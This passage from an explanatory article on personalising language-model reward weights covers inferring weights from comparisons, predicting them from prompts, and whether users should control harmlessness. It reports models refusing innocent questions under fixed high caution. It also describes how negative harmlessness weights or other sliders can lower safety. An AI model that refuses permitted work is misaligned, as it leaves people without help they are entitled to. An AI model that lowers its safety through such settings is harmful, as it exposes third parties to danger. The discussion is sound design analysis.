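The system can infer a user's weights from their choices or ratings. In the earlier example, response A was the most helpful and C the shortest. If a user prefers B to both, their preferred direction lies between −18.4° and −38.7°. If each comparison halved the remaining range, five would narrow DPA's 45° to about 1.4°. People sometimes choose inconsistently, so a real system would need more. Decomposed Reward Models estimated weights from five comparisons per category of preference, and Kim and colleagues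 cite two other methods from 2025 that also fit weights to a user's comparisons. Kim and colleagues object that such methods need data from every user, which may be noisy and go out of date.

**The system predicts them from the prompt.** Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, argue that users struggle to decide, for example, how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in advice about a sensitive political topic. They take responses that people preferred in existing datasets and score each on every attribute. A formula then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

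$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. A small network learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. Developers can use the network to choose training weights, instead of drawing them at random as DPA does, and to set default weights when a user states no preference.

The formula weights attributes by the preferred response's scores alone, so it can give a high weight to an attribute that didn't affect the choice. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and the rejected one scores 2 and −1. If only these two attributes counted, warmth must have decided the choice, because the accuracy scores are equal. But with $\tau = 1$ the formula gives accuracy a weight of 0.73 and warmth 0.27. Adding a point to every warmth score would make the weights equal without changing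 which response anyone prefers. Comparing the preferred response's scores with the rejected one's would avoid both problems.

Predicted weights, such as those from ArmoRM's gating network, also depend on the prompt, not the user. They are a sensible default, but two users with opposite tastes who type the same prompt get the same answer. ProSocialAlign's tests had a similar limit because Banerjee and colleagues assigned the weights by subject area, such as mental health or misinformation.

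#### Can people state weights consistently?

A direct test would be to ask people for their weights, ask again some weeks later, and check both sets of weights against the responses they choose. None of the user studies of these methods did this. UC-MOA's volunteers and those who judged Preference Vectors compared finished responses and were not asked for weights.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, twelve people who used language models for writing every day had to reproduce target texts, once with ordinary prompts and once with sliders and other controls. Two raters checked each result against four requirements. The results met 3.61 requirements on average with the controls and 3.31 with ordinary prompts. Participants also rated the controls higher for adjusting the output, at 5.9 out of 7 against 4.0 for prompts.

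This shows that people can use sliders to reach a goal someone else has set, but not that they know their own preferences as numbers. In the free writing session that followed, participants created 96 sliders and moved them 274 times, or nearly three times per slider. They seem to have found suitable values by trying them and reading the results, as Kim and colleagues expect people to do.

Exact weights may matter less than this suggests. If the Pareto front is a quarter circle, a user whose stated direction is 10° off from their true preference loses 1.5% of the achievable reward, and one who is 30° off loses 13%. The answer itself changes more noticeably. For a user who wants equal helpfulness and brevity, a 10° error can change the scores from 71 each to 82 for one and 57 for the other.

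### Should harmlessness be a user's setting?

Many of these experiments treat harmlessness as one more attribute to trade against helpfulness, which is convenient for research because the two conflict and reward models for both are available. Whether a public product should let users lower harmlessness is a separate question.

One argument for letting users adjust a model's level of caution is that a fixed, high level makes the model useless for some legitimate work, such as answering a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about poisons. In MAESTRO's tests, it also led models to refuse innocent questions. Banerjee and colleagues argue that refusal can also do harm, because a model that only says it can't help leaves people in distress without support when they most need it. They cite clinical work in which empathy kept people engaged. On this view, whether an answer is harmless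 depends on the person and the situation, which the user often knows better than the provider does.

The main argument against letting users adjust harmlessness is that they aren't the only people at risk. Someone who turns it down to get instructions for a weapon exposes others to a danger they didn't agree to. Users who shouldn't have the setting are also the most likely to use it, and Liang and colleagues showed that a negative strength on their harmlessness vector makes the model's responses more harmful.

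The weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in helpfulness outweigh any amount of harm. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 95 for helpfulness and 20 for harmlessness, and a safe one scores 60 and 100. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the dangerous answer wins by 80 to 68. The safe one wins only if the harmlessness weight is above about 0.30. If the safe answer is instead a refusal that scores 5 for helpfulness, the dangerous one scores 100, and the harmlessness scores stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.54. No fixed harmlessness weight below 1 rules out dangerous answers to every prompt.

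Banerjee and colleagues therefore put safety first and apply the user's weights only to what remains. Harmlessness is not one of the five attributes that users can adjust. Rejecting every answer that scores below 50 for harmlessness would remove both dangerous answers, whatever the weights.

Their system enforces the rule less strictly than this description suggests. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, isolate the largest changes in its parameters, and subtract a multiple of those changes from the original model. This makes harmful answers less likely but, unlike a filter that rejects them, can't rule them out. They report the lowest rate of successful attacks among the methods they compared, which is evidence that the model is safer.

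The argument about third parties seems decisive for serious harm, but the drawbacks of refusal are a good reason not to apply the same rule to everything a harmlessness score measures. The score covers rude language, blunt medical advice and dark jokes as well as dangerous instructions. A provider can set a minimum level of caution for dangerous instructions and let adults choose the level for the rest. DPA's experiment with three attributes used a cruder compromise. It never allowed a negative weight on harmlessness, which stops users from asking for harm but lets them give harmlessness no weight.

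Removing the harmlessness setting doesn't fully protect safety, because other settings can change it. If bolder or more obliging answers tend to be less safe, a user who asks for them will lower safety without using a safety control. A provider therefore has to test whether safety stays above the minimum at every combination of the other settings, and four sliders with seven positions each have 2,401 combinations. If the side effects of steering are as predictable as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports, a provider could use forecasts to decide which combinations to test first.
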